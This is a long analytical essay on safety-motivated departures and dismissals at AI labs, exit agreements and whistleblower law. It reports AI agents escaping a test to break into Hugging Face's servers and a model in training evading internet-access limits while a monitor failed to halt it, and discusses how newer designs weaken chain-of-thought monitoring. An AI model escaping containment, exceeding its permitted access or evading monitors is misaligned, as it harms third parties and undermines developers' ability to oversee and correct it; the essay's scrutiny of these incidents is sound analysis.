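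Chughtai wrote that he had "witnessed AI development first hand" at Google and was extremely concerned about where it was heading. He said that current knowledge of how to make AI want what people want was "extremely rudimentary" and urged companies to end their "manic race", according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*.

In these accounts, neither man mentions a Google launch, a shortened test or a refused request for resources. Like Coxon, they objected to the race itself. Engels's choice of employer is mildly informative, because he had offers from two rival labs and preferred an outside evaluator. That suggests he thought he could do more good there, but he made the same judgement about Anthropic and OpenAI as about Google.

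Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, agreed with much of this. The day before Chughtai's post, he endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, saying it pointed "towards the right path forward", though he thought the details needed work. He had also proposed an industry-wide body to set standards for frontier AI.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The more specific complaint about Google, that it released a model before publishing its model card, is not tied to a resignation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had carried out. Google defended the delay by saying that the March release was experimental and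 that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

That defence is weak, because the public could already use the model. A safety report is most useful on the day people get access, when outsiders can still object before the product spreads. But the late model card doesn't show that testing was late. Google may have finished its evaluations in March and taken three weeks to write them up, in which case it neglected only disclosure. The dates therefore support a narrower criticism than the departing OpenAI staff made about rushed testing, although anyone can check the dates without trusting a witness.

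### Meta and the specialists from Virtue AI

The closest case to a safety departure at Meta is a group dismissal. In late June 2026, Meta hired staff from Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. It dismissed the group about three months later, according to the Korean outlet inews24's *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026).

*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying, "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned." The company cited a clash of working styles and said that its superintelligence lab was still focused on safety, alignment and risk management. The clash could mean that the specialists wanted more testing than Meta's product teams would wait for, or that academics and a large company disagreed about how to run a project. Neither report quotes any of the specialists accusing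 Meta of putting products first.

Meta hired respected safety specialists and lost them within a few months. Whether their departure reduced its safety work depends on what they had been doing and who took it over.

### Why fewer people have spoken

Small safety teams would produce few critics even at a reckless company. Suppose everyone who leaves the safety teams at two labs has equally good reason to complain and a one in ten chance of doing so publicly. If 20 people leave the larger lab, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. If five leave the smaller one, it is about 59 percent. Silence from a small team is therefore very weak evidence about how its lab behaves. This could well apply to xAI, where Kim alleges that most of the safety team left after he did, but without headcounts for each lab nobody can say how much of the difference in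 public criticism is due to team size.

Contracts are another possible reason. Kim's claim about his shares, and the fear of retaliation among The Verge's sources, suggest that speaking out can be expensive at xAI. But OpenAI's exit agreements also put departing staff's shares at risk, and several spoke out anyway. Determining whether Google's or Meta's terms are harsher would require comparing the agreements.

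Press attention affects which departures people hear about. Engels posted three weeks after he left, and his exit became news in the days after Coxon's thread. The headline of Barrett's article on the resignations of February 2026 names only OpenAI and Anthropic. But reporters covered xAI's departures that month in detail, so a lack of coverage can't explain why so few people there complained by name.

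The remaining possibility is that the other companies gave their staff less to complain about. The evidence is against this at xAI, where Grok's failures were public and serious. Engels's kind words about Google DeepMind offer some support for it there, because he had already left and was willing to say alarming things about the industry. But nobody is known to have resigned over Google's late model card, so a quiet workforce does not guarantee good conduct. The evidence on Meta doesn't favor any of these explanations over the others.

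Promises may also matter, because a company that promises little gives departing employees less to hold against it. OpenAI's staff could point to the promise of 20 percent of the company's compute, and Anthropic's staff to a written commitment to pause. Kim, too, says he chose xAI because of Musk's warnings about AI and xAI's stated commitment to safety.

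## David Robinson and three dismissed researchers at OpenAI, October 2026

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which contains some of the company's safety promises, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. On 3 October 2026 he explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which criticized the company's habits. The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had dismissed three other safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three believe they lost their jobs because of their safety work. OpenAI denies this.

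### What Robinson reported

Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, which made him one of its longest-serving employees. His team explained the company's models to the informed public on behalf of the people who built them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He is not a programmer or a data scientist, and he was sceptical of warnings about catastrophe when he joined in 2023. He was well placed to know which tests each safety report covered, but less able to judge the engineering behind a failure.

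*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes the essay's argument in order. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's quotations from the essay. Most of Robinson's evidence was already public, but two items are his own observations.

| Robinson's evidence | Where it comes from | What it supports |
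|---|---|---|
| In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI knowing | Published reports on the incident | OpenAI could not contain a model it was testing |
| After OpenAI had tightened security, a model in training got past the limits on its internet access. A monitor alerted staff but did not stop the model as intended | OpenAI's own report | The repairs after July were incomplete |
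| A configuration error at Anthropic switched off some of its own protections | Anthropic's admission | OpenAI is not the only lab with this problem |
| He never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or protecting the financial system | His own observation | OpenAI lacked expertise that exists elsewhere |
| He and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes | His own observation | Pace crowded out improvements to safety |
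| Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, saw a real risk of irreversible loss of control in the near future | Christiano's own words | One of the company's overseers takes the danger seriously |

Robinson does not appear to have named any launch for which OpenAI skipped or shortened a test. None of the detailed press accounts of the essay mentions one. He also gave no example when NPR's interviewer asked how the culture was broken, according to the transcript in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. The omission means more from him than it would from Coxon, because Robinson oversaw the reports that list the tests.

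He may know of a case he is not free to disclose. Or the tests may have gone ahead as planned, and his point may be that a company can run its tests, follow its framework and still lose control of a model. As the framework's lead author, he had some reason to blame the culture rather than the framework.

To refute his remark about colleagues from other industries, OpenAI would only need to name one. It did not do so in the replies that the press quoted. But a single hire would not change much if that person had no authority to delay a training run.

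### The Hugging Face breach and the later alarm

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software) got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The later failure also happened inside OpenAI, during training.

The two incidents support the charge only if OpenAI's hurry to finish its models weakened the precautions around them, since neither incident followed from a decision to sell a model too early. Robinson makes that connection, attributing such mistakes to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

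Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, put more weight on how hard the problem is. She told NPR in late September that AI systems had become so capable that companies struggle to test them in a controlled way. Without a settled science of safe development, she said, all of them are "kind of improvising" (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026). She also described the labs as racing each other, so she would hardly dismiss Robinson's explanation. But if she is right about the science, even a company that took its time might have suffered the July breach.

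The later failure is better evidence for Robinson's claim. Making a monitor stop the model when it raises an alert is ordinary engineering, and a company can test it in advance without knowing how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI had also received a very public warning only two months earlier. The monitor did alert people, so one layer of protection worked, but the alert would have helped little if the model had been able to do serious damage before anyone reacted.

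An outsider cannot tell from either incident who was in a hurry, or why. OpenAI's internal records could show when engineers finished the automatic stop, whether anyone tested it, and whether anyone asked to delay the training run until it worked. If a manager refused such a request to keep a launch date, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI put a product ahead of safety. If nobody thought to test the stop, that would support Robinson's complaint about the culture but not the claim that leaders knowingly chose a product over safety.

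### Does trial and error guarantee failure?

Robinson argued that iterative deployment, which he called trial and error, "guarantees periodic failures" because a company that improves its safeguards in response to problems has to have the problems first. He added that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, and that at some point one will be too large to recover from. He concluded that AI companies need "something much closer to perfection the first time". Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* reproduces this phrase from Bloomberg's report.

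Whether failures are guaranteed depends on how quickly the company learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each release has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one would be about 64 percent over 20 releases and 95 percent over 60, so Robinson would be nearly right. But if OpenAI learned enough from each release to halve the chance for the next one, the chance of ever having a serious failure would be only about 10 percent.

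His claim about growing failures makes the argument much stronger. Suppose the company halves the chance of failure with each release, but the damage from a failure triples because the model is more capable. The expected damage (the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do) then rises by half with every release. After ten more releases it is about 58 times its starting level, even though failures have become far less likely.

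Nobody knows the real rates, but OpenAI's history suggests that the stakes have risen. The company could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days. In July 2026 its agents broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI could not undo that by restoring an older version. Robinson told NPR that releasing models and learning from the results "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots", but that agents acting in the world need far more rigour and redundancy.

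Redundancy means having several safeguards, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. If a company has three safeguards and each fails one time in 20, all three will fail together only one time in 8,000, provided the failures are unrelated. That assumption is reasonable for a tired mechanic and a faulty warning light, but less so for an AI system that is good at finding weaknesses, because whatever gets it past one safeguard may also get it past the others. Robinson made a related point on NPR when he asked what would happen if a model became better at getting out of its container than people are at keeping it in.

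Aviation and nuclear power are also less clear-cut counterexamples than his essay implies. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, though sympathetic to him, points out that these industries learned their methods from disasters that killed thousands of people. They too used trial and error, over many decades, and could do so because even a terrible crash leaves investigators alive to study the wreckage.

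His argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI could fail irreversibly, and how soon. He told NPR that the dangers he worries about most, including loss of control, are probably "still a little ways out".

Robinson asked for two changes, the second of which would demand far more of AI companies than the first. The first is to draw on safety expertise from other fields, which they could start doing next week. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes his view that AI companies "don't know how – but other people do". Other fields do know how to handle alarms, backups and incident reviews, but nobody in aviation knows how to make an AI system behave well when no one is watching, so he also wants new science. Mint quotes him as wanting it "before we create systems significantly more capable than the ones we have today." Taken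 literally, this would mean halting progress at the frontier for as long as the science takes, which could be a year or several decades.

### OpenAI's reply to Robinson

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was making sure that its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He listed four improvements, which Bot Mutiny relays:

- stronger security in research and testing environments;
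- training that teaches models to complete tasks responsibly;
- more work with third-party evaluators;
- better real-time monitoring, to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

These are sensible answers to the incidents Robinson cited, but they don't answer his main objection, which was that OpenAI waits for a failure and then repairs its safeguards. The company replied with a list of such repairs and did not address the pace of launches or the lack of experts from other industries. Its assurance about capability is also hard to reconcile with what happened in July, when OpenAI failed to contain a model it already had.

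The company's position is closer to his than it seems from the exchange, because it had already accepted the standard of aviation and nuclear power as a long-term aim. They disagree about whether a company may keep building more powerful models before it meets that standard.

Robinson discussed this with Ezra Klein of the New York Times in his first interview after leaving. He said OpenAI kept publishing warnings about its models but continued to train and deploy them. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that he described the activity inside the company as frenetic, with staff close to exhaustion, even as its leaders spoke publicly about slowing down.

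Robinson saw both the warnings and the launches firsthand. But the framework he drafted allows OpenAI to release a dangerous model once its safeguards are sufficient, so the question is whether those safeguards were sufficient. Infobae also reports his claim that the pace never changed, which seems too strong for his last weeks there. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Altman had said in August that it was "a good time to slow down", according to thezvi.

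### Why readable reasoning matters

Korbak, Balesni and Wang had a narrower concern than Robinson's. Since late 2024, OpenAI has sold "reasoning" models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it to check for harmful or dishonest plans. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that argued for preserving this ability. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

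Researchers have not established that a model's written reasoning fully matches what happens inside it, and poor training could teach a model to write something other than its real reasons. But as Understanding AI points out, much of what investigators know about the Hugging Face breach comes from this written reasoning. Without it, OpenAI would have known what its agents did but much less about why they did it.

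Newer designs could weaken this source of information. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, then writes a token, which is a word or part of a word. In a conventional model, information goes through the stack once per token, so a model that needs to do a long calculation has to write a lot along the way. A design called recurrent depth sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model can use the same layers more than once before it writes anything.

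As an invented and much simplified example, suppose a problem needs 2,000 layers of processing, one after another. A model with 100 layers has to write at least 20 tokens to do that much processing. If it uses its layers twice for each token, it needs only 10 tokens, and if it uses them ten times, it needs only 2. The model does the same amount of work in each case, but a person reading along has fewer tokens to read.

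The design is also commercially attractive. Understanding AI explains that a 100-layer model that uses its layers twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model, while needing less memory and costing less to run. A company that adopts the design gets a better and cheaper product that its safety staff may find harder to supervise.

OpenAI introduced the technique with GPT-6 Astra. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that people find it harder to detect problems by reading the model's reasoning. In an independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing out its reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the next best model succeeded 20 percent of the time, odds of one to four, Astra would succeed about 68 percent of the time.

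Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the change was modest. He wrote that the number of steps between one token and the next, in Astra and the company's other current frontier models, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His comparison is reassuring about how far OpenAI has taken the design, but it does not contradict the system card. A model can learn to do more with the same number of steps, and smarter models may write less anyway, so the new design may not explain the whole decrease.

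Pachocki also said he shared the worry about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI had written in 2025 that reading the chain of thought might be "one of the few effective methods we have for supervising superhuman models". A year later it made Astra its flagship model, although its own report showed that the method had become less effective.

That is firmer evidence for the charge than anything in Robinson's essay, because OpenAI published the finding itself. The finding shows that the company made a trade, but not why. OpenAI may have judged that other safeguards made up for the loss, or that a small loss was acceptable in return for a more capable model. The disclosure also counts in the company's favour, since outsiders might otherwise have had trouble measuring the decrease.

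### How the three lost their jobs

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that in the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that make reasoning less readable. Balesni sent colleagues a link to it, and by August he and others had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says OpenAI gave him permission to discuss the internal proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

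Korbak meanwhile worked with METR, which OpenAI had allowed to conduct a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. METR brought in Greenblatt to help. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the article "confused", but within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

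| | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through channels the company had not approved | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any | It found mishandling of sensitive information, but has not specified which |
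| Jasmine Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and all three say they never got a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled. OpenAI does not seem to have disputed this. It wrote in its public statement of 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published", but did not describe the breach.

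Wang's case is the most puzzling. If the access was acceptable, OpenAI must have objected to something else she did, or the reason she says it gave her was not the real one. OpenAI could clear this up in one written sentence, but doing so might reveal what the email said or expose the company to a lawsuit.

### What each side has failed to show

OpenAI has not publicly identified any secret that the three passed on. The researchers deny sharing its secrets with any outsider, and Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators named as the suspected source of the leak, denies giving confidential information to The Information. The researchers cannot easily prove their denial, because some of the messages that might have cleared them no longer exist. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which is plausible, so OpenAI would need evidence beyond the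 missing messages to show that the researchers were hiding something.

The researchers have not shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views either. Korbak wrote that he believed his warnings about monitoring were the cause. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritising safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". This is almost exactly the claim that labs put products ahead of safety, and Balesni was directly involved, but he is inferring the company's motive. None of the researchers has produced a message in which a manager connected the dismissals with their advocacy.

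Public criticism alone is unlikely to explain the dismissals. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, but so had hundreds of other OpenAI employees, most of whom the company did not dismiss. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. While still at OpenAI, Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent.

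The three people OpenAI dismissed had also been central to its safety disputes, which looks suspicious but would be unsurprising whether OpenAI was retaliating or sincerely looking for a leak. thezvi quotes an observer who connected at least one of them with each of the summer's main safety efforts, including the METR inquiry and the campaign for readable reasoning. Such work involves constant contact with outsiders, so the people who do it are also the most likely to break a rule about outside contact or to come under suspicion after a leak.

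Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, thought the company had explained too little. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that the kind of information involved was crucial to judging whether such a drastic step was justified. His view carries some weight because in 2024 he had attacked the idea of letting safety staff disclose company secrets at their own discretion, and he still opposed unlimited freedom to do so.

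OpenAI may have decent reasons for saying little, such as the privacy of former employees. It may also have learned that giving specifics can backfire. Aschenbrenner says the company told him explicitly which action got him fired in 2024, and thezvi thinks this made OpenAI look worse.

Part of the conflict would exist whatever anyone's motives were. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside investigators from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. A model's design is commercially valuable, and according to the three researchers it also affects whether people can supervise the model. OpenAI can't keep the design completely secret and also let outsiders check it thoroughly. Secrecy can also serve safety, since a rival could otherwise copy a technique that makes models harder to monitor.

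### The open letter and the weeks that followed

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organizations. They also asked for clear rules about such contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are."

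A research leader told OpenAI's staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. Publicly, OpenAI wrote that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. thezvi observed that the company would have said it supported all three requests whether or not it meant it, so its later conduct is more informative than its statements.

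OpenAI only partly agreed with the letter on monitoring. According to the letter, as long as companies rely on reading their models' reasoning for safety, they "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability." OpenAI agreed that preserving this ability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but did not promise to stop such developments on its own. If the other labs had not signed anything, OpenAI could release a successor to Astra whose reasoning is harder to read without contradicting its statement.

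Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. His account is second-hand, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it under their own names. Whether OpenAI meets the letter's request for clear rules is a better test of open discussion there. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies", and it could publish its policy on outside contacts without discussing anyone's personnel file. Employees would then know whether a conversation like Balesni's with Greenblatt is allowed.

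OpenAI made some progress on outside auditors. Later in October it announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic announced a broader arrangement around the same time, giving METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. But Anthropic told its employees not to share model designs with METR because of the risk of leaks. Under either company's arrangement, then, outside evaluators may not see the designs that worried the three researchers.

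## How far a former employee's word can be trusted

Most of the researchers who criticized AI labs when they left published no documents, and many gave no example. That doesn't necessarily make them less credible, because some may not have been free to say more. Until late May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares worth millions of dollars if they criticized it at all.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

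On 17 May, the day Leike posted his thread, Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement forbidding them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. This non-disparagement agreement also forbade them to admit that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

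Five days later Vox published OpenAI paperwork that shows how the company pressured departing employees. In a letter, OpenAI told them to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their shares. In two cases, though, the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. A representative warned one person that not signing "could impact your equity".

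When one former employee sought legal advice and still refused, OpenAI changed the threat. It told him he would not be eligible for future tender offers, the occasional sales where people can sell shares in a private company for cash. Shares he could never sell would have been worth little to him. OpenAI could have carried out this threat and still said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

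Altman apologized on 18 May and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' shares or block their sale. He may not have read every clause, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Piper first reported that he had given it up, but OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, so he may well have kept them, though he could not have counted on that when he refused.

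On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their shares or enforce the non-disparagement clauses, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It made an exception for "mutual" clauses, in which the company has also promised not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. The exceptions may be few, but people senior enough to negotiate a mutual clause are likely to know a lot.

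The reversal let people give their opinions but did not free them to publish confidential evidence. OpenAI also did not promise that critics could take part in tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had been able to sell "regardless of where they work", which does not rule out excluding them for what they say.

Because of the agreements, a warm goodbye from anyone who left OpenAI before the reversal, including Sutskever, is weak evidence that the person was content. Leike looks somewhat braver for posting his thread before OpenAI had released anyone from the clause. Under the terms as written, he was presumably risking his shares whether or not he had signed.

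### What a vague accusation shows

The more often critics with good evidence have to withhold it, the less a critic's vagueness should count against them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 50 of 100 critics have strong internal evidence, but confidentiality keeps 45 of them from revealing it. The 50 critics without evidence are vague too, so 45 of the 95 vague critics, or about 47 percent, have evidence. That is barely lower than the 50 percent chance an outsider would have guessed before hearing the accusation.

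If people could speak freely, and only 10 of the 50 with evidence withheld it, the chance that someone making a vague claim had evidence would fall to 10 in 60, or about 17 percent, and vagueness would be a good reason for doubt.

This calculation means that an accusation's vagueness should not count for much against it, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the accusation. A critic can often be more specific without revealing any secrets. Sharma, for example, gave the title of an internal document he had written about accountability at Anthropic, so a court or a journalist knows what to ask for.

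### What whistleblower law protects

The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that whistleblower laws did not cover dangers that break no law. California partly filled this gap with SB 53, enacted in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. The whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025).

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come about in one of three ways:

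- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Other employees can't use this provision, but older California law protects them if they report a violation of SB 53 itself, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. This protection is useful because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A large developer that bypasses its own framework now breaks the law, not just a promise as it would have in 2024.

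The table shows how these rules would apply to complaints like those from earlier years if a covered employee in California had made them in 2026. A court might apply them differently.

| Complaint | Would SB 53 protect a report to the state? |
|---|---|
| The safety team did not get the compute the company promised | Probably not, unless the company misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk |
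| The company skipped a test that its published framework requires | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| The team had only a week for its tests | Only if the framework required more, or the hurry left a specific catastrophic danger |
| A new feature could harm emotionally vulnerable users | Probably not, because the harm does not fit the definition of catastrophic risk |

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It does not explicitly protect someone who tells a newspaper or posts on X, even in an emergency.

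The law is less clear for former employees. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from making these reports, but it doesn't mention people who have left. A court might include them, though a researcher who wants to be sure of protection would do better to report before resigning. Contractors are worse off, although AI companies often hire them to test models. California Assembly analysts listed the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections among the changes to the bill.

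The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover both former employees and contractors. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track it that September. On 17 September, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report dangerous or unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). Such a request does not by itself cancel a confidentiality agreement.

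SB 53 is stronger on retaliation. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This matters because outsiders can rarely establish an employer's motive. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is tiny for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

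Laws like this could even lead researchers to include less evidence in their public accusations. A researcher with a damaging document is now safer giving it to the attorney general and saying little on X. California exempts such reports from its public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymized, combined information about them, starting in 2027.

### Jobs, shares and loyalties

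Leike joined Anthropic in the same month that he criticized OpenAI. Employees of a rival lab benefit a little if OpenAI looks careless, which is a reason to trust his account somewhat less, particularly if he was already discussing the job when he wrote his thread. But a researcher who had concluded that OpenAI neglected safety would naturally look for a lab that promised to do better. His new job also can't explain why about six other people described the same shortage of compute to Kahn.

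OpenAI pointed to this kind of interest in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the company, which noted in reply that some of them now worked at Anthropic.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told the court in a declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. But Markov told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. That gave him a reason to keep quiet, probably a stronger one than any his current employer gave him to speak, so he is a fairly credible witness to what Altman told employees. The signed documents are still better evidence of what Altman had the opportunity to know.

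Coxon also kept shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November 2026, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why he had not given them up. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," Coxon replied, according to NDTV. The answer is embarrassing, but it does not make his criticism of OpenAI less believable, because a shareholder has a reason to play down the company's faults. The shares would be more of a problem if he had attacked only OpenAI's competitors, but he criticized OpenAI and Anthropic in the same thread.

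He also told the Stanford audience that he was not sure he had been right to leave and might return to an AI lab. That gives him a reason to be polite to future employers, yet he claimed that the labs give only "lip service to slowing down" so that their staff don't leave en masse. This is a serious accusation about motives, but in NDTV's account he mentioned no conversation or document to support it.

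Safety researchers also stand to gain jobs and influence from higher spending on safety. That could lead them to overstate the danger and the shortage of resources, and research leaders often want more compute anyway. This incentive is weaker for Coxon and Zarkesh, who worked on making models more capable, and it hardly applies to Hitzig, an economist who objected to advertising. But people outside the safety teams can have other reasons to speak. The podcast host Rob Wiblin has urged staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public, so dissenters can expect admiration from people who agree with them.

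A former employee who is honest and has nothing to gain may still wrongly assume the whole company is like their team. Suppose a lab moves ten researchers from long-term alignment to testing its next model. Their old colleagues will see safety work shrink, while their new colleagues will see it grow. Either group could describe its own experience accurately and still be wrong about the company as a whole.

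More witnesses from the same circle would not correct this. Most of the twelve in Markov's group had worked on AI safety or policy. They included Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Rosie Campbell, all of whom had criticized OpenAI or would do so elsewhere. These five may well have discussed their views with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people who had never met.

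Kokotajlo's willingness to lose nearly $2 million is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. He quit because he did not trust OpenAI to act responsibly around the time of AGI, which is a forecast, and he heard about the test in India from colleagues. People willing to make large sacrifices may also be the ones most certain of the danger, who are not necessarily the best informed.

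The companies' defenders deserve the same scrutiny. Current employees usually hold shares that lose value if the public distrusts their employer, and executives tend to hold more. So when two Anthropic team leaders publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote, their agreement was more informative than praise for the company would have been.

### Who gets heard

Reporters cover researchers who quit with a warning about human extinction, but seldom those who leave quietly for a start-up or stay because the safety reviews seem good enough. Readers therefore hear from an unrepresentative group, even if everyone in it is telling the truth.

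The number of public critics depends on how many people leave, what share of them think the company put products first, and what share of those are willing to say so publicly. Three imaginary labs show how little we can learn from that number.

| Lab (all figures invented) | People who left | Leavers who think products came first | Share of those who say so publicly | Public critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
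| A | 400 | 20 (5%) | 60% | 12 |
| B | 400 | 240 (60%) | 5% | 12 |
| C | 40 | 24 (60%) | 50% | 12 |

Each of the three labs has 12 public critics among its former employees. They make up 3 percent of leavers at Labs A and B, and 30 percent at Lab C. Only a small minority of leavers at Lab A share the critics' view, while most at Lab B do. A newspaper that reported only the 12 critics could not tell its readers which kind of lab they had worked for.

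Restrictive contracts reduce the share of people who speak, so a lab that uses them may resemble Lab B more than its number of critics suggests. They can also create a misleading trend. Suppose 100 people leave a lab each year and 40 of them think it neglects safety. In the first year, because of an exit agreement, only one of the 40 speaks publicly. The lab then drops the agreement, and the next year ten of the 40 speak. The number of public critics has grown tenfold, although the lab's safety work is no worse. This may explain some of the increase in criticism of OpenAI after May 2024.

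An anonymous survey could show what share of researchers have the same complaint, if an outside body ran it and included people who had left. A survey of current staff alone would make a lab look better each time an unhappy researcher resigned. The questions should be about events, such as "Did you ask for more testing time before a launch, and what happened?" Investigators could check those answers against launch records, which makes them more useful than answers to "Does your company take safety seriously?" The survey would also need a high response rate, since people with a grievance may be more likely to reply.

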